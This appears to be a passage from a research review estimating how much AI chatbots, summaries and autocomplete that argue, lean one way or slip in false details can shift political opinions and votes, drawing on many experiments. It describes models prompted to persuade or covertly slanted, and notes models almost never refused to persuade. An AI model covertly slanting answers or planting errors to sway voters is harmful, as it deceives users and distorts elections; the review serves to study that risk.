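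Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with 0.30 points more persuasion, or 3 points for ten claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, so other differences between the strategies may explain some or all of this pattern. The correlation is also very uncertain because there were only eight strategies. The estimate is 0.77, but values from 0.09 to 0.99 are plausible.

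The models' claims became less accurate as they used more information. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers also combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions, and estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

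The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand says, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make information up, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

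### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which an advocate argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others discussed the same policy with an AI model that supported it. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

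On a second issue, opposition to a higher minimum wage, the figures were 5.9 percentage points for an advertisement and 13.6 for the models. This comparison is less reliable. A technical fault had replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took the advertisement's figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

In two earlier experiments, the same three researchers and others had found that two older Claude models had no advantage over advertisements. The newer models may have done better because they are more capable, but they also wrote more. The median conversation contained 614 words from the model in August 2025, compared with 281 in the later of the two earlier experiments. Nobody has yet compared the models with an advertisement that takes up as much of a voter's time. *Science* and *Nature* had both published comparisons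 of AI with advertising or written messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders and found that it was also more persuasive than they were.

In November, when every model argued against the participant's own view, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of a net 18.7% of participants, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5, 14.7% for Gemini 3 and 11.8% for Grok 4. Telling the models to use facts and evidence made Claude more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. In 4,790 conversations, Chen, Kalla and Le found no link between persuasion and the use of named sources or numbers, while suggestions of concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest link. The figure of 0.30 points per claim may therefore not apply to newer models.

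The models almost never refused to persuade. The one exception in the November experiment was a conversation in which Claude presented both sides. An owner who wanted to turn one of these models into an advocate might only have to change its system prompt, with no special training.

### The cost of finding someone to persuade

A campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot. In their 2025 paper on persuasion risks, Chen and colleagues estimated what this would cost:

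cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ share of those people persuaded

One cost estimate assumes that a conversation persuades 5% of people, roughly the effect that remained after five weeks in the same researchers' experiment. Recruiting someone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and running the model cost $2.39 per person, or about $48 per persuaded voter. The cost per persuaded voter was $53 with advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat, and $74 with advertisements that offered no payment.

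Chen and colleagues estimated that conventional video advertising costs 100 dollars per person persuaded. This number depends on a guess about how much of an advertisement's effect remains outside an experiment. They asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%, but used the lowest answer, 1%. An advertisement would then persuade 0.05% of viewers, at a cost of 5 cents per viewer. With the median answer, it would persuade 0.7%, and the cost per person persuaded would fall to about 7 dollars, far below that of the chatbot. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the experiment. Their figures therefore don't establish that AI persuasion is cheaper than video advertising.

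Their evidence on scale is more convincing. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the one-dollar offer, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

Nobody has to pay or interrupt people to get them to talk to an assistant they already use. If 8% of American adults, or about 21 million people, ask an AI about an election, that is nearly 20 times as many as the advertisement would bring in. Running the model costs about 5 cents per conversation, which would come to 1 dollar per persuaded voter if every conversation were as persuasive as in the experiment. The company would have paid those 5 cents anyway to answer the question, and slanting the answer adds almost nothing to the cost.

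The assistant's slant on a topic such as nuclear power reaches only people who happen to ask about it, whereas a campaign can send its advertisements to undecided voters in a close district.

### From arguing to answering

Answers from a widely used assistant are not necessarily as persuasive as the conversations in these experiments. Participants had agreed to spend several minutes on a political subject, and the model argued for one side the whole time. Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited through Prolific engaged more willingly with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta's advertisements. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters outside an experiment also hear many competing messages and can ignore any source they like.

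Other differences between these experiments and everyday use could make the real effect larger. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, and regular users of an assistant probably trust it more than the average person. Each experiment also tested only one conversation or message, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users get to know and trust them.

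The 200-word messages are probably the closest match to ordinary use, since someone who asks what a reactor costs may read one answer and leave. Their effect of 6 to 7 points is still a high estimate, because those messages argued openly for a position. Counting claims gives a much lower estimate. If a slanted answer contained two more claims against nuclear power than a fair one, it would move the reader by about 0.6 points, at 0.30 points per claim. This leaves out any effect of wording, emphasis or omitted favourable facts.

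## What slanted answers do to people who only asked for information

A voter who asks an assistant what a reactor costs wants a fact and has not agreed to hear an argument. Five experiments come closer to this situation than those in which models argued for a side. In the five, participants read history summaries, looked at a page of search results, wrote a short essay or asked a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy. Most had no warning that the AI text leaned one way.

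### History summaries with an unplanned lean

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a slant that nobody had asked for. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments.

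Each person read about both events in one of four versions, chosen at random. One version came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told it only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate, so they could differ only in emphasis, wording and choice of facts.

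Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should serve social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones.

To compare these results with other experiments, they have to go on a scale from 0 to 100:

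$$\text{points} = 100 \times \frac{\text{change on the original scale}}{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}$$

A scale from 1 to 5 has four steps, so each step equals 25 points on a 100-point scale. The default summaries therefore moved opinion by 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 points compared with Wikipedia. With roughly 480 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from just above zero to nearly 5 points.

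GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal framing to similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian. But Shu and colleagues measured opinions only for the strike and the student protests.

The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by almost the same amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points on the five-point scale. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with what the model had learned in training. If so, an owner might get a weaker effect by slanting a model against its existing lean than by pushing it further the same way.

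### A one-sided summary among balanced search results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 experiment in which 2,004 American adults saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. A control group of 396 people saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word summary of them by GPT-4o, which had been instructed to stress only the benefits or only the harms.

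The summary added no information to the page, so its effect came from selection and emphasis. Participants rated the food or practice on six-point scales, such as bad to good, where each step is worth 20 points out of 100. Summaries of benefits made attitudes 7.5 points more favourable, and summaries of harms made them 8.0 points less favourable. Both effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation. They are slightly larger than the 6 to 7 points by which 200-word messages moved attitudes in the British experiments, where the model argued openly. The topics were different, but a short summary with no open advocacy can evidently shift attitudes about as much.

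A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes by 9 to 10 points, compared with 5 to 6 for one in the middle. The difference was statistically clear only for summaries of harms. Google puts most of its summaries at the top, so the larger figure is more realistic for a search page.

The summaries affected support for policies, such as restrictions on raw milk sales, less evenly than they affected attitudes. Summaries of harms moved support by 6.8 points, while summaries of benefits moved it by 1.3, too little to distinguish from chance. The averages make sense only if the researchers reversed this scale, because otherwise people who read about harms would have wanted fewer restrictions. A referendum is a choice of policy, so the average of these two effects, about 4 points, is a better guide to the nuclear vote than the 8-point effect on attitudes.

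### Writing with a biased autocomplete

Some people encounter an assistant's slant while they are writing. In *Science Advances*, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues described two experiments in which a total of 2,582 participants wrote short essays in a word processor. The 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, each about 24 words long, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group got no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

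Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that biased auto-complete suggestions shifted people's views by almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so seeing the arguments cannot fully explain the shift.

About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted as well. This is weaker evidence than the main result because these people were not a random group and may differ in many ways from the average person who writes unaided.

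The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. People who wrote with the biased suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while people who wrote unaided did not. About three-quarters of those who got AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warnings about the bias did not reduce its effect.

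An earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), used a similar method with 1,506 people writing about social media. The effect therefore isn't limited to one topic or one version of the software. But helping someone write an opinion is different from answering a question. The 12 points apply best to a student who uses the assistant for an essay on nuclear power, and are probably too high for a voter who reads only one answer.

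### Questions to a chatbot about obscure policies

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, learn about two little-known topics by asking GPT-3.5 whatever they liked. One topic was a policy that conservatives tend to support, either covenant marriage (which limits the grounds for divorce) or unilateralism in foreign policy. The other was a policy that liberals tend to support, either the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against illegal trade in wildlife and plants) or zoning that permits apartment buildings. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

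Participants treated the model much like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. In one conversation, a Republican who was inclined to support apartment zoning asked the conservative model what the term meant. The model explained it, and its later replies repeatedly brought up opponents' arguments about traffic, crowding and property values. The participant went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing.

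Compared with the neutral model, the biased models had a clear effect in five of eight combinations of party, topic and bias. After talking to the conservative model, both Democrats and Republicans became less favourable to the Lacey Act or apartment zoning, and Democrats also became more favourable to the conservative policies (covenant marriage or unilateralism). Both parties became less favourable to those conservative policies after talking to the liberal model. The other three combinations probably showed no clear effect because people already agreed with the biased model or because the neutral model had moved the comparison group the same way.

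Fisher and colleagues report these effects as logistic regression coefficients, which do not convert directly into points. The average coefficient over all eight combinations is 0.68, counting shifts towards the model's side as positive. Dividing a logistic coefficient by 1.8 gives a rough equivalent in SDs, here 0.38. When planning the study, the researchers assumed an SD of 1.8 on a scale from −3 to 3, equivalent to 30 points on a 100-point scale, so the effect is about 11 points. This figure is very rough because the assumed SD comes from a pilot with 30 people and describes how much opinions varied, not how much changes in opinion varied.

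In a second task, the same participants played a mayor who had to divide spare funds between public safety, veterans, education and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved about 8.4% of the money from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved about 8.4% in the opposite direction. These were the largest shifts, and they are measured against each group's initial budget, not against the budgets of participants who used the neutral model. Nearly half of the participants also asked the model for its opinion, so the task measures the effect of biased advice more than the effect of biased information.

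The most recent experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), concerns ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. Participants got information from an AI that leaned either for or against the system, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The abstract describes the lean's effect as strong and flattery's as smaller, but gives no figures.

### The effects on one scale

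The table leaves out ranked-choice voting, for lack of a number.

| Experiment | What the effect compares | Original result | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Shu and colleagues | Default AI summary and Wikipedia | 0.10 on 1–5 | 2.5 |
| Shu and colleagues | Liberal AI summary and Wikipedia | 0.21 on 1–5 | 5.3 |
| Shu and colleagues | Conservative AI summary and Wikipedia | 0.11 on 1–5 | 2.8 |
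| Xu and colleagues, attitudes | One-sided summary and no summary | 0.375 (benefits), 0.398 (harms) on 1–6 | 7.5 and 8.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, policy support | One-sided summary and no summary | 0.063 (benefits), 0.340 (harms) on 1–6 | 1.3 and 6.8 |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Biased autocomplete and unaided writing | almost 0.5 on 1–5 | about 12 |
| Fisher and colleagues, opinions | Biased and neutral chatbot | average coefficient 0.68 | about 11 (rough) |
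| Fisher and colleagues, budget | Before and after talking to a chatbot of the opposite leaning | 8.4% of the budget | 8.4 |

### Why some effects are five times as large as others

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how slanted the text was. GPT-4o's default summaries had a lean that most readers would miss, while Xu and colleagues' summaries left out one side entirely. The history experiment is the fairest comparison, because the same model wrote about the same events each time. In that experiment, deliberate liberal framing had about twice the effect of the default lean, though with groups of this size the true ratio could be quite different.

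The questions people were asked also matter. Xu and colleagues asked people about raw milk after showing them a summary about raw milk. Shu and colleagues asked about strikes in general after an account of one strike in 1919, so readers had to generalize from a single old case. Reading an answer about nuclear power before a vote on nuclear power is more like reading the raw milk summary. The 2.5 points may therefore be too low an estimate for an equally mild slant on a question that voters will soon decide.

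The effects in the table are smallest for reading, larger for talking and largest for writing, but this order may partly reflect how biased the models were, because the experiments in which people talked or wrote used strongly biased ones. Only Williams-Ceci and colleagues randomly assigned people to read arguments or to write with suggestions, and they found evidence that writing has an extra effect. None of the five experiments tested whether talking to a slanted assistant does more than reading the same material.

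### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Nearly everyone has heard of nuclear power, and many people have an opinion about it, so results from obscure topics could exaggerate how much a slanted answer would change their views. When models were told to persuade, their effects were also much larger for a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs than for the choice between Harris and Trump.

Xu and colleagues asked participants to rate their familiarity with the health effects of their topic from 1 to 6. For summaries of benefits, the effect on attitudes was 3.8 points smaller for each extra step of familiarity. That is half the average effect, so people two steps more familiar than average would hardly have changed their attitudes. For summaries of harms, familiarity made no clear difference to attitudes. This matters for the nuclear example because a slant against the power stations would mostly stress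 harms such as accidents and waste.

The finding is less solid than the main result. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity after people had seen the page, and a summary can make a topic feel familiar. People who know more about raw milk may also differ from others in education, diet or trust in official advice.

The other experiments had mixed results. Prior exposure to ranked-choice voting weakened the effect of biased information about it. Fisher and colleagues found similar effects when they repeated their analysis with only the participants who knew nothing about the topic. These participants made up between 53% and 75% of each party, depending on the topic. This is a weak test of whether prior knowledge matters, because even the excluded participants may have known little about covenant marriage or the Lacey Act. In the second autocomplete experiment, opinions moved even though the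 topics included the death penalty, on which most people have a view. Dolan reports one overall result for the four topics, so opinions on the death penalty may have moved less than opinions on fracking.

People can also be familiar with a topic but not its details. A voter may have supported or opposed nuclear power for decades without knowing what the proposed reactors would cost or where the waste would go. If she asks the assistant about these, it gives her information she didn't have.

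It seems reasonable to start by estimating that one slightly slanted answer about nuclear power immediately shifts beliefs by 2 to 5 points. GPT-4o's default lean had an effect near the low end of that range, and its deliberate liberal framing had one near the high end. Counting two extra claims gave a much lower estimate of 0.6 points, but that method ignored wording and emphasis.

### Paid participants

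Xu et al. and Fisher et al. both recruited paid participants through Prolific. In the search experiment, participants spent an average of about a minute and a half on a single page of results. Many people using a real search engine probably spend less time, and some will skip the summary altogether. If half of users skip it, an effect of 5 points among readers becomes 2.5 points among everyone who saw the page.

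But the experiment already includes some of this inattention. The 7.5 and 8.0 points are averages over everyone whose page had a summary, and only about three-quarters of them said they had noticed and read it. Inattention should also reduce the effect less for a chatbot, because people rarely type a question and then ignore the answer. People who choose their own question may even pay more attention than participants paid a dollar to look at a page about sweeteners.

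Paid participants might also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which would exaggerate the measured effects. Williams-Ceci and colleagues guarded against this by mixing in questions on unrelated topics. Their participants also mostly denied that the AI had influenced them, which makes it less likely that they were trying to please.

A newer worry is that some participants let an AI fill in the survey. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that respondents suspected of using AI in a survey about drones answered six of nine opinion questions differently from everyone else. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones recording them in private spaces. Careless clicking could explain these differences equally well, but it would make the measured effects too small. If one participant in ten answered at random, a true effect of 8.3 points would appear as 7.5.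 An AI that reads the slanted page before answering could make the measured effects either too large or too small.

Together, these problems probably lower the estimate for summaries that people come across while searching, perhaps by as much as half. There is less reason to lower it for answers that people asked for.

### Opinions measured at once

Participants in the history, search, autocomplete and chatbot experiments gave their final opinions during the session in which they saw the AI text. The second autocomplete experiment took its first measurement weeks earlier, but took the rest in that session. The effect of 2 to 5 points therefore applies to a voter who has just read the answer. If half of it lasted until polling day, 1 to 2.5 points would remain.

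The figure also comes from a single session, and repeated use could raise it. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell, senior author of the history study, calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. His experiment did not test this.

### Comparison texts that may lean themselves

The 2.5-point gap in the history experiment is between GPT-4o and Wikipedia, which is not necessarily neutral. If Wikipedia's accounts lean left, GPT-4o's effect compared with a neutral text is larger than 2.5 points. If they lean right, part of the gap comes from Wikipedia's slant. Comparing the liberal and conservative AI summaries with each other avoids this problem. The gap between them is 0.31 on the five-point scale, or nearly 8 points, an average of about 4 points for each direction of slant.

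Xu and colleagues balanced their control page by giving it four results on each side, but an equal split is not always fair. Health authorities advise against drinking raw milk, so an accurate summary would mostly describe its dangers. Compared with such a summary, one that covers only the benefits would probably move readers by more than 7.5 points, and one that covers only the harms would probably move them by less than 8.0. For nuclear power too, the size of the slant's effect depends on what the voter would have read in a fair answer.

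A fair answer can also change opinions. For *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policies with one of six widely used models that had no instructions to persuade. A control group talked to the models about travel. On questions about American politics, people who had discussed the policies changed their answers by an average of 9.4 points out of 100. That average includes changes in both directions and the ordinary variation when people answer a question twice, so the public average would move much less. The average shifts tended to go in the same direction as in earlier meetings where citizens studied balanced material and debated the same proposals.

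Some of an assistant's effect on opinion is therefore ordinary learning, and an experiment that compares a slanted answer with no answer may count this learning as an effect of slant. Comparing a slanted answer with a neutral one can instead hide an effect of slant. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot made both Democrats and Republicans more favourable to the Lacey Act and apartment zoning, so the liberal chatbot appeared to have no effect on these topics by comparison. Comparing one assistant with another would also hide any lean that they share. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effects of their six models, which could mean that all six were fair or that they leaned alike.

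## Whether small, targeted inaccuracies are enough to change minds

Most of the texts in these experiments were biased throughout. An assistant could also get just one detail wrong in an otherwise accurate answer. For example, it might explain correctly how a reactor works, how safe it is and how little carbon it emits, but say that the new power stations will cost 12 billion dollars when the true figure is 10 billion. This error would lose the project a vote only if the reader believed the figure and liked the project less because of it. In experiments, people often accept a new fact, but their view of the policy or politician usually changes much less.

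### What people learn from an assistant

People learn political facts from assistants. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for information on politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. Earlier estimates from American surveys ranged from 8% to 15%. Of the British respondents who had used chatbots this way, 87% considered the chatbots accurate.

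The researchers also ran trials with 2,858 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell. The gap between them widened by 0.26 more for the researched topics, in units of the researchers' statistical model, which don't convert simply into points. The gain differed by only 0.02 between chatbot and search.

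"As effectively" is a little too strong, though. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbot users may have learned anywhere from about a third less to half more than search users. That range extends beyond the differences of up to 0.05 that Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat as negligible. But Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also found little difference between ChatGPT and Google in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. Their ChatGPT users were confident in what they had learned.

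In another trial, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for one side, and people's knowledge improved as much as with the ordinary model. This is only weak evidence that a biased assistant does no harm. The researchers chose the side at random, so conversations that pushed people towards a false claim would largely offset those that pushed them away from one in the average.

*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute of this research, which it led, concludes that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That is reasonable for assistants that are mostly accurate, like those in the trials. But if people accept an assistant's facts this readily, they will probably accept a false claim too, and someone using a search engine is more likely to see another figure that contradicts it.

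A study of average knowledge could easily miss such an error. If an assistant makes seven of a reader's beliefs more accurate by one step each on the answer scale, and makes an eighth, about the cost of the reactors, less accurate by one step, the reader's average accuracy still rises by three-quarters of a step.

### A few errors among true statements

The closest test of this situation measured memory. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI summary of the article or discussed it with a chatbot, and in half of these cases the AI mixed false details with true ones. Afterwards, participants said which of 15 points, ten real and five false, the article had contained.

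In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), people who had talked to a misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest real ones. A misleading summary had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which 200 people watched a video. A chatbot then interviewed some of them and slipped false details into five of its questions. On average, these people falsely remembered 36.4% of the details, compared with 21.6% for those who answered the same kind of questions in a written survey and 10.8% for those who weren't misled.

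By the same process, a voter who has read the government's leaflet on nuclear power might discuss it with the assistant and later remember the 12 billion figure as coming from the leaflet. But neither experiment measured what people believed about the world or whether they had changed their minds.

The best figures for political beliefs come from false claims that circulated without AI. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments with 17,681 people in the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign. Participants saw real Facebook posts, videos and fake news articles, and rated how certain they were that the claims were true. Seeing one false item raised belief in its claim by an average of 4.3 points out of 100, but the effect was clear in only half of the 24 tests. Many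 people distrust a stranger's Facebook post, so the same claim would probably be more convincing from an assistant they consider neutral.

### From a fact to an attitude

Coppock and colleagues also asked how warmly people felt towards the politicians and groups in the false stories. These feelings changed by less than half a point out of 100, and one passage of the article gives less than a quarter. The two steps from error to attitude can be written as a product:

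change in attitude = change in belief × share of that change that carries over

If belief moves by 4.3 points and attitude by at most 0.5, no more than 12% of the change in belief carries over to attitude. If attitude moves by at most 0.25 points, no more than 6% does.

Other experiments have looked at the same gap by correcting false beliefs. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues gave people a news article during the 2016 campaign about Donald Trump's claims that crime was rising. Some versions added FBI statistics showing a long decline. In one of the two samples, the statistics lowered Trump supporters' average belief that crime had risen from 4.17 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, equivalent to more than 20 points on a 100-point scale. Their opinion of Trump did not clearly change.

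This result is less conclusive than it is often taken to be. Trump's supporters who saw the statistics rated him 2.5 points lower in one sample and about 5 points lower in the other, and chance could explain both differences. The experiment rules out a change in attitude as large as the change in belief, but not a drop of 5 points. A second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, corrected a claim about jobs. Five days later, the share of Trump's supporters who meant to vote for him was 1 percentage point lower among those who had seen the correction, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The experiments by Coppock and colleagues were much larger and provide stronger evidence that attitudes hardly move.

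The longest series of such tests is on immigration. The political scientist John Sides writes on the website Good Authority that Americans put the foreign-born share of the population at 28% when it was 12%. Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018) quotes another article by Sides, in which people lowered their estimates by 6 percentage points after seeing the true figure and by 11 after an explicit correction. But *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) found that correct information had little consistent effect on attitudes in seven experiments over 11 years.

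A 2016 draft by Hopkins and colleagues describes four of the experiments that told people how many immigrants there are. In 2006, people whose guesses were corrected wanted immigration restricted more than people who only guessed, by about 6 points out of 100. In 2008, people who read the correct figure wanted it restricted less, by about 7 points. Two experiments in 2010 together showed a difference of 2.5 points, small enough to be due to chance. Corrections had no larger effect on the people who had overestimated the most. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that many people guess a high number because they already dislike immigration, so correcting the number doesn't change their attitude.

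In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2025) found a similarly weak effect when they corrected beliefs about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare. They point to "shifting goalposts", where people who lose one reason for a view rely on another. For example, an opponent of nuclear power who learns that reactors cost less than she thought may still object to the waste.

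### When attitudes follow

In some experiments, new facts did change attitudes. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020) describes one in which Americans guessed five statistics, including immigrants' share of the population and their rates of unemployment and imprisonment. The half who then saw the correct answers became more supportive of legal immigrants. They saw five facts, though, and some were about what immigrants are like, which may matter more to people's opinions than how many there are.

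*Immigration is difficult* reports another success in changing minds. Few Americans know how hard it is to immigrate legally, and telling them showed more promise for changing their policy preferences than challenging their settled beliefs about immigration's size or effects. A false figure for a cost of nuclear power that voters have never thought about could therefore shift their opinions more than a false figure for a risk they have argued about for years.

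In the British trials, political views shifted along with knowledge. On topics people had researched, agreement with progressive statements rose by 0.23 relative to conservative ones, almost as much as the 0.26 rise in knowledge. The chatbot and the search engine had nearly the same effect. But participants spent about 18 minutes on two topics and could read arguments as well as facts, so the effect of a whole research session is little evidence of how much one wrong number would change their views.

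False claims can also change attitudes in ways that corrections don't undo. *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (Barrera, Guriev and colleagues, 2020) showed 2,480 French voters misleading statements about refugees by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate in the 2017 presidential election. The statements were highly persuasive. Adding the official figures improved voters' knowledge but did not change their policy conclusions or their support for Le Pen. This seems to be partly because any mention of immigration, true or false, made the issue more important to them. An assistant that brings up reactor accidents in every answer might have a similar effect, even if its figures are accurate.

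Apart from Le Pen's claims and the stories from 2020, most of this evidence comes from correcting false beliefs, because researchers are reluctant to mislead people. Correcting a belief that someone has held for years may be harder than giving a wrong figure to someone with no prior belief. This evidence could therefore understate how much an assistant's errors would change beliefs about unfamiliar details.

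### How much one false detail might do

Another way to estimate the effect of an error is to use the 0.30 points per claim from the British persuasion experiments (plausibly between 0.23 and 0.38). For an answer about nuclear power, this gives three different results, depending on the error:

- The assistant adds one false claim against the power stations and changes nothing else. Support falls by 0.30 points.
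- It replaces a true favourable claim with a false unfavourable one. Support falls by up to 0.60 points, if losing a favourable claim matters as much as gaining an unfavourable one.
- It gives the cost as 12 billion dollars where it would have given 10 billion. The number of claims stays the same, so the predicted effect is zero.

The last result is clearly wrong as a general rule, since a cost of 100 billion would worry almost anyone. The error comes from applying the 0.30 to something it does not measure. Hackenburg and colleagues got the figure by comparing the average results of eight persuasion strategies, which differed in more than their number of claims. To measure the causal effect of one false detail, researchers would have to give two groups the same answer with only that detail changed.

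The same data also suggest that inaccurate claims are no more persuasive than accurate ones. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which about one was inaccurate. At 0.30 points per claim, the inaccurate one would account for about 3% of the average effect of 9.4 points.

A different method, using figures from the 2020 election, gives a similar upper limit of about 0.5 points per false item. Views on a building project are probably easier to change than feelings towards a famous politician, though, and a cost figure bears directly on whether the project is worthwhile. If an assistant's error moved belief about the cost by 20 points, about as far as the crime statistics moved Trump supporters, and 12% of that shift carried over to support for the project, support would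 fall by 2.4 points. For one modest error about a familiar subject, 0 to 0.5 points seems a fair estimate, perhaps a tenth of the 2 to 5 points estimated for an answer slightly slanted throughout.

No published experiment seems to have put one or two errors into an otherwise accurate political answer and then measured readers' attitudes or votes, perhaps because the effect would be so small. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 109,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. Asking people's opinions beforehand would reduce this to about 23,000 per group, if those answers predicted the later ones as well as they did in the Canadian election experiment. The British experiments had nearly 77,000 participants in total, so a test of this size is possible.

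### Obscure questions

An error should have most effect where the reader knows least. One simple way to describe this is

new belief = old belief + *w* × (assistant's figure − old belief)

where *w* is the weight that the reader gives to the assistant. Someone who has followed the debate and is fairly sure that the power stations will cost 10 billion dollars might give the assistant's 12 billion a weight of 0.1, and end up at 10.2 billion. Someone with only a vague guess of 10 billion might give it a weight of 1 and end up at 12. The same error then moves the second person's belief ten times as far.

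But few people ask obscure questions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that political conversations with AI range over public services, taxes, courts, war, diplomacy and parties, and that most are practical. Seeking information, writing and working with documents make up 89.5% of what users send. Questions about any one detail of energy policy must be a tiny share of these conversations.

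Suppose that 10% of voters ask about the power stations in general and read the wrong construction cost, which lowers their support by 0.3 points. Another 1% ask what it will cost to dismantle the reactors, and a wrong answer lowers their support by 3 points. Each error lowers average support nationwide by 0.03 points. Errors on many obscure questions would add up to more, but the assistant would then be wrong about much of the subject, much like the thorough slant tested in earlier experiments.

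### Undecided voters

A small shift in opinion changes only the votes of people near the middle. In a hypothetical country, 1 million voters are spread evenly along a 100-point scale of support for nuclear power, and 100,000 of them ask the assistant about it. If an error lowers these users' support by 0.3 points, about 300 of the 10,000 users between 45 and 55 drop from just above 50 to just below it, and no other users change sides.

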